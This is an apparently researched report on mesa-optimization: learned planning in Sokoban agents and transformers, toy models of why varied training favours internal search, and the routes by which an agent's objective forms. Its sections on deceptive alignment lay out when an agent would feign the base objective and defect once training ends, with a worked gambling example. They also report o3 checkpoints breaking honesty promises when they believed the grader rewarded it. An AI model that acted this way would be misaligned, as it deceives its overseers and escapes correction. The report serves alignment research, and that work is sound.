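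- **Searching for the sake of a stable objective.** The policy searches over plans and judges them by the same criterion from one situation to the next.

The controller u_t = −0.21·x_{t−1}, which stabilized two opposite systems in an earlier example, depends on history but doesn't learn. It applies the same rule at every step and never identifies which system it is controlling. The gripper that tracks the odds that a cube is light does learn, because each lift improves its next choice. But it doesn't search over plans, since it can choose a grip just by checking whether those odds are better than even.

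A car's route planner searches through many possible routes, but it has no fixed destination because the driver supplies one. Its stable objective could be described as finding a short route to whatever address the driver enters, but that describes its job, not a particular place it is trying to reach. A chess program does have a stable objective, because it evaluates moves in every game by whether they lead to a win.

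The chess program can also choose its move from the current position, with almost no memory of the game and without learning anything during it. So a policy need not acquire these abilities in a fixed order, and evidence that it learns from its history is not necessarily evidence that it is partway to planning.

### The argument that diverse environments favour search

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so picking one plan out of 1,024 takes ten bits. They suppose that a policy needs some minimum number of bits to perform well in an environment. Training can supply these bits in advance by tuning the policy's heuristics, or the trained policy can supply them during use by searching. For noughts and crosses, simple rules are enough, and training can supply all the bits. Chess has far too many positions for that,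 and the strongest programs search during the game.

Training has to spread its effort over every environment, while a policy that searches can direct all of its effort at the one it is in. Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a toy model. Let P be the optimization power of training, N the number of distinct environments, x the power that the trained policy applies in each environment, and f(x) the part of P that training must spend to build a policy capable of this. The remainder, P − f(x), goes into tuning, divided among the N environments. Training then favours the x that maximizes

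(P − f(x))/N + x,

provided that f(x) is no larger than P.

Suppose P = 100 and f(x) = x². Setting the derivative, 1 − 2x/N, to zero gives x = N/2, up to a maximum of x = 10, where f(x) uses up the whole budget P.

| Number of environments | Policy's own optimization, x | Cost of building it | Tuning per environment | Total per environment | Total with x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
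| 10 | 5 | 25 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With two environments, internal optimization raises the total from the 50 bits that tuning alone would supply to 50.5. With 20 environments, the whole optimization budget goes to internal optimization, which doubles the total from 5 bits to 10. With more than 20, the total stays at 10 bits, while the total for a policy without internal optimization keeps falling.

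Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't require many environments. A list of every turn in a long maze is long, whereas a program that finds a path through any maze can be short. If training favours simple solutions, it could produce a policy that searches even when there is only one maze. Memory should also make search more likely, because it lets a calculation continue over several steps. A penalty on computing time should make search less likely and favour rules worked out during training.

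### What the toy model assumes

The model assumes that each environment needs a completely different policy, which isn't true of ordinary domain randomization. A simulator can sample a million different cube weights, but a single rule for updating the estimated weight and choosing a grip works for all of them.

A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose a fraction s of all tuning helps in every environment, and only the rest has to be divided. Each unit of tuning then contributes s + (1 − s)/N to each environment instead of 1/N. This is the same as replacing N with an effective number of environments,

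N_eff = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N),

which can never exceed 1/s. If 10% of tuning is useful everywhere, N_eff stays below 10. The policy's own optimization then stays below 5, and at least three quarters of the budget still goes into tuning, even with a million environments. If half of the tuning is useful everywhere, x stays below 1.

The kind of variation should therefore matter more than the amount. Changes in friction mostly require small adjustments to a shared way of moving. Puzzles in which every layout needs a different sequence of moves are closer to the model's assumptions, although some habits are useful across layouts. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague, since one can divide the same set of environments into instances at different levels of detail.

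The cost function f(x) = x² may also be unrealistic. It makes small amounts of internal optimization so easy to add that some is worthwhile even with two environments, but a real search procedure may be useless until most of its parts are in place. Suppose instead that f(x) = 50 + x² for any x above zero, and that f(0) = 0. Then the best x is zero for up to 14 environments and about 7.1 for 15. Even with 15, training might not reach that value. Hubinger and colleagues point out that gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it can miss a good algorithm that is surrounded by bad ones.

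They also assume that f(x) doesn't depend on N, because a search procedure looks much the same in any environment. This is reasonable when the policy can see how its environment works. But when the rules are hidden and differ between environments, the policy must infer them before it can predict what a plan will do, and learning to infer them gets harder as the rules become more varied. Hidden variation could therefore encourage inference without making search any easier to learn.

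The model gives us reason to expect more search in some kinds of varied training, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular agent searches.

### The 2020 dispute over a slot-machine player

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang and others at DeepMind trained recurrent networks on families of related tasks. In some tasks, an agent repeatedly chose between slot machines whose payout rates it didn't know. With its weights fixed, the trained network tried the machines and then settled on the better one. A 2018 follow-up used the same idea to model the brain's prefrontal cortex.

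In 2020, Adam Scholl wrote about an interview in which Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, recalled that a second learning algorithm had emerged unexpectedly inside a network. This seemed to require only a network with memory, training by reinforcement learning, and a series of related tasks. Scholl took this as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce internal optimizers. It seemed especially telling that the network revised its choices faster when payouts changed often than when they were stable, because this meant its learning rate could differ from that of the algorithm that had trained it.

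The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the result followed from basic theory. A player who doesn't know which machine pays best has to use past payouts to choose well. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so it should find one that uses past payouts. Networks that search internally and networks that don't should both pass this test, so passing it is almost no evidence either way.

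Shah was willing to call the network's behaviour a learning algorithm, but he objected to treating it as new evidence about internal search. He added that if "internal optimizer" covers anything that learns during use, then any generally intelligent agent trained this way will be one by definition, and no experiment could make that more or less likely. Evan Hubinger agreed that the result wasn't evidence about the internal structure of such networks.

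Scholl answered that the researchers had run the two-step task, a test meant to reveal that structure. The agent first goes left or right. Left usually leads to room A and right to room B, but sometimes the agent ends up in the other room. One room gives a reward more often than the other, and the agent has to find out which.

Suppose going left leads to room A 80% of the time, and going right leads to room B 80% of the time. The better room pays out 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. The agent goes left, unexpectedly lands in room B, and receives a payout. An agent that simply repeats rewarded actions would go left again. But the payout raises the probability that B is the better room from 50% to 80%. If the better room stays the same, going right next time has about a 61% chance of a payout, compared with 39% for going left. The trained network made choices that reflected this difference,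 which the researchers interpreted as a sign that it had learned a model of the task and was looking ahead. Scholl thought that sounded like search.

The test rules out an agent that just repeats whichever action was rewarded. It is much weaker evidence of looking ahead, because a policy could make the same choices without generating and comparing plans. It could keep one number, its current preference for room B. A reward in B or a failure in A raises the number, a reward in A or a failure in B lowers it, and the policy goes right whenever it is positive. If the connections between actions and rooms never change, the policy can store them in its weights. Even if they varied between episodes, a second number to track them would be enough.

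Scholl also found it hard to imagine how a recurrent agent could reliably find the exit of a maze without something like search. The maze agent of Duan and colleagues searches the maze by walking through it. It may also search through possible routes before it takes a step, but we can't tell from its path lengths whether it does.

Shah's objection seems right about the evidence. The experiments establish that the network runs a learning rule in memory, and the changing learning rate shows that this rule can differ from the one used in training. But they provide almost no evidence about whether the network searches over plans.

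### Control without search

Whether the absence of search should be reassuring is a separate question. In *Selection vs Control*, an essay responding to Hubinger and colleagues, Abram Demski divides optimization into two kinds. A selection process can try many candidates, score each one, and keep the best. Training a neural network in simulation works this way. A control process takes a single path through the world and can't undo its actions. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which must keep correcting its course because it can't go back and try another.

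A slot-machine player is a controller, like the missile, because each pull wins or loses real money even though it also provides information about the machine. A chess program combines control and selection. It plays each real game only once, as a controller does, but chooses each move by searching through many imagined continuations. According to Demski, putting a search inside a controller is the best way known to build very powerful controllers.

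Hubinger and colleagues count only selection, meaning search over possible options, as optimization. Demski worries that this leaves out systems that could still do harm. A thermostat typically stores a target temperature and keeps the room near it without searching, and plants reach complicated ends in complicated surroundings with no apparent search. A learned policy that pursues a target without search might push powerfully toward the wrong outcome. Demski tentatively suggests that it would be less likely to do so through a planned betrayal, because it doesn't reason explicitly about plans.

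Demski doesn't claim to have a formal definition, and ends the essay by asking whether selection and control are two kinds of system or two ways of analysing the same one. Even this loose distinction is useful for adaptive agents. The robot hand and the slot-machine player are clearly effective controllers, but finding out whether they contain a selection process requires looking inside the network.

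### A learning rule inside a transformer

The clearest view of a learned learning rule comes from sequence prediction. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) studies transformers trained to predict sequences produced by simple random systems. In the basic case, each item is roughly a linear function of the previous one, and this function is fixed within each sequence but differs between sequences. The transformer isn't given the function, so it has to infer it from the items so far.

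The researchers proposed that the network fits a small model of its own to each sequence. If Φ stands for the parameters of that model and s_t for the item at step t, the best Φ minimizes the squared error on the transitions already seen,

L(Φ) = Σ ½ ‖s_{t+1} − Φ·s_t‖².

In the sequence 1, 2, 4, each number is double the one before. The network predicts the next number by multiplying the last one by Φ, which starts at 0 and moves against the gradient of the error with a step size of 0.1. The first step gives Φ = 1 and a prediction of 4. The second gives Φ = 1.5 and a prediction of 6, and the third gives 1.75 and 7. With more steps, the prediction approaches the correct answer, 8. These steps all take place in the network's activations.

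Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a single simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent exactly. When they trained such a one-layer network, it learned to do almost exactly that. Deeper networks combined gradient steps with a rescaling of the inputs that makes each step more effective. In standard transformers, the first layer learned to pair each item with the one before it, which provides the examples that later layers need. As the sequence grew longer, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers fell almost exactly as they did for the researchers' algorithm with three and seven steps. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to predict well rather than to imitate the transformers, which makes the match more convincing.

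This result is stronger than those of the slot-machine experiments because it concerns the computation itself. In the simplest kind of network, the trained weights have the structure the theory predicts. The evidence for full transformers is more indirect, consisting of matching errors and of probes that decoded the next item more accurately from later layers.

*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) analyzes a one-layer linear transformer theoretically and identifies a condition on the training data under which the transformer learns to perform gradient descent. When the condition fails, the trained network does not in general perform ordinary gradient descent. Training on sequences therefore does not always produce this kind of learned rule, even in such a simple architecture.

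Von Oswald and colleagues call the learned procedure a mesa-optimizer. The name is defensible because the network adjusts parameters to reduce an error. But these are the parameters of a predictor, and the error measures how well that predictor fits past data. The procedure is a sophisticated learning rule in memory, but it doesn't search over plans, since the network has no actions to plan and no outcome to bring about. The simplest version can calculate each improvement directly, without computing the total error.

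### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The best evidence for learned planning comes from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The player has to get every box onto a target but can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents by ordinary reinforcement learning, without giving them a model of the game or a planning procedure. Their best design was a three-layer recurrent network that updates its memory three times before each move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels with four boxes.

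Guez and colleagues tested whether the agent used thinking time by forcing it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. This raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network showed no such improvement. They deliberately defined planning by behaviour, so the result does not show what the agent computed during the extra steps.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on an agent with the same design. For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Probes trained on the agent's memory did far better than probes trained on the board. When drawn as arrows, the memory probes' predictions usually formed connected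 paths from boxes to targets.

The arrows also changed in ways that resemble search. Several paths grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In some levels, an obvious but impossible route appeared first, and then a longer one that worked replaced it. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately with each update of its memory, although the board hadn't changed.

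Bush and colleagues then altered the plans. They built levels that could be solved by a short route or a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. They used directions learned by the probes to edit the agent's memory, so that it marked the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as pointing along that route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with vectors from untrained probes.

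| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | With random vectors | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The policy clearly uses these representations to act, which the experiments with the robot hand's memory never showed for cube size. The interventions alone don't show that the agent searches, because researchers could redirect a route that came from a fixed habit in the same way. The evidence for search is the plans' gradual improvement, which is an average over 1,000 episodes, and the discarded routes, which are selected examples. Together with the interventions, this evidence makes a search over plans by far the most natural explanation.

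There is less evidence about the criterion that guides this search. The probes decode routes but not a score for each route, so they don't locate the explicitly represented objective that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. A separate question is what such a search would optimize for outside the training puzzles.

Sokoban also differs from the environments in most of this report because nothing in it is hidden. The agent sees the entire board and the rules never change, so in principle the best policy needs no memory. The network seems to use its memory to carry a partly finished plan from one step to the next. The agent's success therefore doesn't show that learning to infer hidden parameters leads to planning. The transformers of von Oswald and colleagues don't show this either, because they infer a hidden rule without planning.

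### Whether more levels produce more planning

If the toy model is right, agents that train on more Sokoban levels should rely more on search. Sokoban fits the model's assumptions fairly well, since a sequence of moves that solves one level is usually useless in another. But some habits, such as not pushing a box into a corner with no target, are useful across levels, which should weaken the effect.

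Guez and colleagues trained networks on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 levels, and compared their three-layer design with a smaller, one-layer network that updated its memory once per move. Networks trained on more levels did better on new ones. With 10,000 training levels, the gap between success rates on training levels and new ones was 6.5 percentage points for the larger network and 33.5 for the smaller. One might expect the opposite from the transformers described earlier, in which extra capacity could make memorization easier. The larger network may have had a smaller gap because its repeated updates let it work out a solution step by step, which the smaller network could do less well.

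Networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share even of those levels, so the small training set did not simply produce memorization. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set contains enough easy levels to lead the agent gradually toward harder ones. The number of levels therefore affects both how well an agent learns and what kind of solution it learns.

These comparisons count solved levels, so they don't measure how planning inside the network depends on the number of training levels. Bush and colleagues trained their agent on a single large set of levels, but they tracked its planning during training and found that extra thinking time began to help as the plans became readable in its memory. Later in training, that benefit is an unreliable measure of planning. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a similar agent began to benefit from extra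 thinking time within its first 70 million training steps. The benefit then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent no longer needed the extra time to solve them.

A direct test would be to train the same network on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels, then apply the probes and interventions of Bush and colleagues to each version. The versions compared should solve the same share of new levels, because otherwise a difference in planning might only reflect a difference in skill. If the versions trained on more levels build longer plans, revise them more often and follow edited plans more reliably, variety probably encourages search. If all three plan equally well, the puzzle itself may make search worth learning, and 1,000 levels would already be enough.

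## Where an adaptive agent's own objective would come from

A network that searches over plans needs a criterion for choosing among them, but engineers don't write it. Training scores only the network's behavior, so it shapes the criterion indirectly, through the plans the network picks. Hubinger and colleagues argue that after enough training on diverse tasks, an internal optimizer will probably have to represent the whole base objective somewhere, because it would keep losing reward with only a partial version. They describe three ways this could happen.

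### Three routes to the base objective

Suppose an internal optimizer in the red-door maze searches for routes to red things, and its designers then add blue doors and stray red boxes to the training mazes. The network now loses reward whenever it heads for a box. Training could fix this in any of three ways:

- **Internalization.** Training changes the criterion until the network searches for routes to doors. The base objective is then part of the weights.
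- **Corrigible alignment.** The network forms a model of what earns reward, as part of its knowledge of the mazes, and training changes its criterion to "whatever that model picks out".
- **Deceptive alignment.** The network forms the same model but still searches for ways to reach red things. It goes to doors because it predicts that training would otherwise change its criterion.

All three networks go to doors in every training maze. They would behave differently from one another if the designers began to reward windows instead and the networks could observe the rewards. With their weights fixed, the first would still go to doors and the second would switch to windows. The third would switch to windows for as long as it expected to be modified for failing, and then go back to red things.

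The second network follows the base objective, so if its designers mistakenly reward something they didn't intend, it will pursue that.

An agent internalizes the base objective only if pursuing any simpler objective would lose reward somewhere in training. An objective that takes n bits to write down has up to 2ⁿ − 1 shorter alternatives, which is 1,023 for 10 bits and over a billion for 30. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that training a complicated objective into a network this way would be very difficult. But training needs fewer environments than there are alternatives, because one maze can rule out many at once. If each maze eliminated half of those remaining, 30 mazes would be enough for a billion, though the harder part is finding such mazes.

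In the other two routes, information about the objective enters through the network's inputs, so skill at inference makes these routes easier. A slot-machine player observes its payouts, and the Minecraft assistant sees what its partner builds. Their weights need to contain a way of using this evidence, but they don't need to contain the objective itself. Randomizing only the physics gives an agent no such evidence about its objective, however well it learns to infer the size of a cube.

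The first two routes can be hard to tell apart in an agent trained on changing goals. One could describe the Minecraft assistant as having internalized "build what this person has planned" and working out the plan during each game, or equally as having a criterion that points to its model of the plan. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour until someone changes the rule that connects the plan to the reward.

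### Which route training would favour

Hubinger and colleagues compare the routes by the information, computation and training each one needs.

The argument from description length assumes that training favors networks that take less information to specify. An internalized objective has to be complete in the weights, because an agent that already has its final criterion has no reason to revise it in response to what it observes. On either of the other routes, the weights can leave out whatever the agent's inputs will reveal. If these premises hold, a preference for short descriptions counts against internalization. For example, to make early humans care directly about spreading their genes, evolution would have had to build in a model of DNA, which their senses could not reveal. A desire for food takes much less information to specify.

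The strength of the argument depends on the size of the goal. Suppose the objective takes K bits to specify, the inputs reveal r of them, and the machinery for inferring and using those bits takes m. Internalizing the objective takes K bits, while the other routes take K − r + m, so they are shorter only if r is larger than m. In a network that already recognizes doors, "reach a door" might take only 20 bits, which leaves little to save. If the objective takes 1,000 bits, the inputs reveal 800, and the machinery takes 300, the total falls to 500. An agent that already infers friction might reuse some of its machinery, which would make m smaller. The argument therefore fits an assistant with a complex goal that its inputs largely reveal much better than a robot with one short reward formula. The first premise is also uncertain, because some transformers trained to predict sequences learned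 a short general rule and later replaced it with a long list of memorized tasks that was more accurate on the training data.

Limited computing time, by contrast, favours internalization. An agent with the objective in its weights can spend all its computation on planning. One that points to a model must first work out what the objective is, and a deceptive one must also look out for a safe moment to pursue its own goal. With a fixed amount of computation, both should plan slightly worse. Hubinger and colleagues add that the extra computation could be trivial compared with what a hard task requires.

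Time pressure also favours stored objectives, whether or not they are the right ones. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' illustrations, a child who cares only about spreading its genes has to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who cares about avoiding pain, a stored proxy, knows at once that stubbing its toe is bad. They expect this pressure to be stronger in complex environments, because such environments offer more proxies and make the full calculation longer.

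Their argument from speed concerns an agent that is already deceptive but has an incomplete model of the base objective:

1. The agent sometimes makes mistakes that lose reward.
2. Each mistake gives the agent evidence about the base objective and also leads training to adjust its weights.
3. The agent may learn a great deal from one observation, while gradient descent changes the weights only slightly.
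4. Once its model is accurate, the agent stops making mistakes. Training then has little left to correct, so the criterion stays as it is.

Most criteria that fit the training data are proxies, so the one that survives is probably a proxy too. In the earlier maze with two candidate goals, an ideal agent needed only two informative rewards to become almost 99% sure of its goal. But the third step works best if the agent can build on what it learned in previous episodes, and AdA and the RL² maze agent lose their memory when an episode ends. The argument also assumes the agent is already deceptive, so it can't explain how the agent became deceptive.

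Hubinger and colleagues doubt that the second route will be common. A criterion can point to a model of the base objective only after the network has such a model, and by then the network may already be pursuing that objective as a means of satisfying its existing criterion. Its behaviour would then need no correction, so training would not push the criterion to change. This reasoning applies only to an agent with a goal that outlasts the episode, which it would want to protect. A slot-machine player needs no such goal to learn to track payouts, because doing so earns more within the episode.

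### When an agent would have a reason to deceive

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate deception with a small grid that an agent visits five times. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can modify the agent after the first and second visits, but not after later ones. If the agent goes to B on the first visit, training makes it go to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times.

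Even an agent that couldn't tell which visit it was on might gamble. If it goes to B with probability p on each visit until training modifies it, it can expect to reach B

p + p(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²

times. This is highest when p is 5/9, or about 56%, where it comes to 1.13 (the paper gives a best probability of 61%).

The agent in this example knows all the rules. In general, Hubinger and colleagues set three conditions for deceptive alignment:

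1. The agent's objective extends beyond the next change to its weights, or it has some other way to gain more by defecting later than now.
2. The agent can model the fact that training selects it for a particular base objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
3. The agent expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

Without the first condition, the agent has no reason to protect its criterion and will pursue it now. Without the second, it does not connect its behavior in this episode with what it can achieve later. Without the third, it gains nothing by waiting.

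No randomized robot controller is known to meet these conditions. The robot hand's memory resets between episodes, and its reward gives it no incentive to influence later ones. Its inputs are positions and targets, which contain no information about training. An agent could more easily acquire a lasting objective if its actions had consequences across episodes. If its inputs contained traces of changes to its weights, it could also learn to predict those changes the way it learns other dynamics, without an explicit concept of the training algorithm.

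Skill at inferring the environment bears most directly on the third condition. A deceptive agent has to judge when training is over, and Hubinger and colleagues list the move from a simulator to the real world among the signs it might detect. A policy that can infer the size of a cube might also be able to distinguish real tendons from simulated joints. Domain randomization works against this, because it aims to make the real world look like one more simulated variation. A policy that detected the change anyway would also need a reason to act on it.

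Language models are closer to meeting the second condition. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons unprompted about how its actions might shape later training, in environments that don't mention training. For example, it considers that training could reinforce a misaligned action and make similar ones more likely. In the paper's examples, the model seemed to think it was protecting the goals its developers intended, so the reasoning is evidence of an ability that deception requires, but not of deception.

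### Agents with no objective to find

The three routes assume that the network has a criterion separate from the rest of its computation. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes a related assumption. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the resulting agent need not represent reward or pursue it. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of a robot that grabs trash whenever its trash detector fires near the centre of its view. The robot may clean a room very well, but no part of it represents a clean room as a goal. Asking whether training had internalized the base objective would be a mistake, because the robot has no criterion for training to write that objective into.

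This objection is very strong for controllers like the robot hand, because a collection of learned responses explains their behaviour at least as well as a search does. It is weaker for the Sokoban agent, which revises its plans before it moves, although the probes found its routes without finding a score for each. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Even if the objection holds, an agent can still be unsafe. For example, the trash-grabbing robot may grab an important letter that its detector mistakes for trash.

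### Altering the reward that an agent observes

*Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) proposes a way to test what goal an agent pursues. Experimenters train the agent with its most recent reward as an input. After training, they alter that input so it no longer matches the original reward, and see whether the agent keeps pursuing the original goal or switches to what the altered input favours.

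In the maze, experimenters could show the agent a reward of 1 whenever it touches a window and 0 when it reaches a door. If it keeps going to doors, its goal is stored in its weights. If it switches to windows, it relies on the input. It may have a criterion that points to the reward, or it may have no criterion and have only learned to return to places where it was rewarded. A deceptive agent would also switch while it believed it was still in training. To expose such an agent, the experimenters would have to convince it that training had ended.

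Two earlier results come close to this test. Grigsby and colleagues' simulated walker ignored new reward signals, and the agent trained with expert partners kept following a misleading partner despite the penalties. Agents trained on many reward functions do follow new ones, so a failure to switch may mean only that the agent never learned to use the reward signal.

### Models taught that graders and users disagree

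A related test on language models changes what a model believes about reward rather than the reward it observes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its users and developers or its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

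In one experiment, researchers generated thousands of documents describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy leans toward the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'.

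The documents had to describe two parties with conflicting preferences. In preliminary experiments, they described only one party's preference, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that EU law supposedly required, reasoning that the leadership would endorse the law. To check the improved method, the researchers trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for each model.

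They then tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often, while their choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
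|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and roughly 70 at the late one. Training on the documents showed that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted. The documents didn't make it dishonest, since it had broken its promises about as often before it was trained on any of them.

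These results show that a model's behaviour came to depend more on its beliefs about reward, but they don't show why it seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect another goal, so the test can't separate the second route from the third. It also can't show that variety caused the change, because the later checkpoints had simply received more training.

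The increase may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Differences in the models' abilities or training might explain the different results.

Language models can also infer which kind of training environment they are in. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easy to cheat in from those that are not, and that the distinction grows during training. When researchers steered the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. This resembles the robot hand's estimate of cube size more closely than the o3 experiment does, but here the hidden property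 concerns how the model is scored.

If a model does seek reward, adding more varied environments may not correct it. The mouse that always ran to the corner lost reward when its designers moved the cheese, so selecting levels by regret could expose the mistake. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts its grader loses no reward in any environment, so its regret is always zero and selecting levels by regret would not expose it.

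### Why more varied training might favour seeking reward

Variety in training environments could even encourage reward-seeking. Suppose training makes 1,000 updates, split evenly among the environments. A strategy specific to one environment improves only from updates there, while a general strategy such as reward-seeking also gains a fifth as much from each update elsewhere. With one environment, both get the benefit of 1,000 updates. With 100 environments, each specific strategy gets the benefit of 10 updates, while the general one gets the equivalent of 10 + 0.2 × 990, or 208.

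*Physics of RL* models this kind of transfer mathematically. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or relies on skills specific to the environment, and both approaches can eventually succeed. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the specific skills, it becomes more common as the number of environments grows, so more variety can make up for a lower starting probability. The model assumes that improving the environment-specific skills does not improve the reward-seeking approach, which the essay says is probably unrealistic. One reader objected that arithmetic also transfers widely without being a form of reward-seeking. The model therefore supports a prediction about general strategies but doesn't explain why reward-seeking would be the one that wins. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that it could win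 because reward is a simple goal and pursuing it requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning, but notes that the same properties make several related goals plausible.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more formal framework that breaks down the change in how common a trait is into the training pressures responsible. The researchers checked it on several training pipelines and models. The aim is to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address them. Confirming that the framework accounts for changes in traits does not show that variety made a particular model seek reward.

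*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a similar approach with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with success. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success, the share rises to

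(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 23%.

A trait can spread without causing success. In the paper's simplest experiment, reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. The equation still tracked the trait's spread very well. But a trait that no action displayed could not spread, however well it would have correlated with reward.

That limit matters for randomized physics. OpenAI's o3 learned about graders and tests from text before its reinforcement learning began, so it could already reason about them. The robot hand doesn't receive its reward as an input, and nobody has found anything in it that represents a grader. Varied physics can still favour a general strategy in the hand, but the only one available is to learn how the cube moves and adjust the grip. AdA and the maze agent fall in between, because they receive their rewards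 as inputs and can learn to repeat whatever was rewarded. If the goal is always the same, varying only the physics gives them little reason to depend on that input. If their designers also vary the reward functions, following the input becomes useful in every task, and the altered-reward test could measure how much the agents rely on it.
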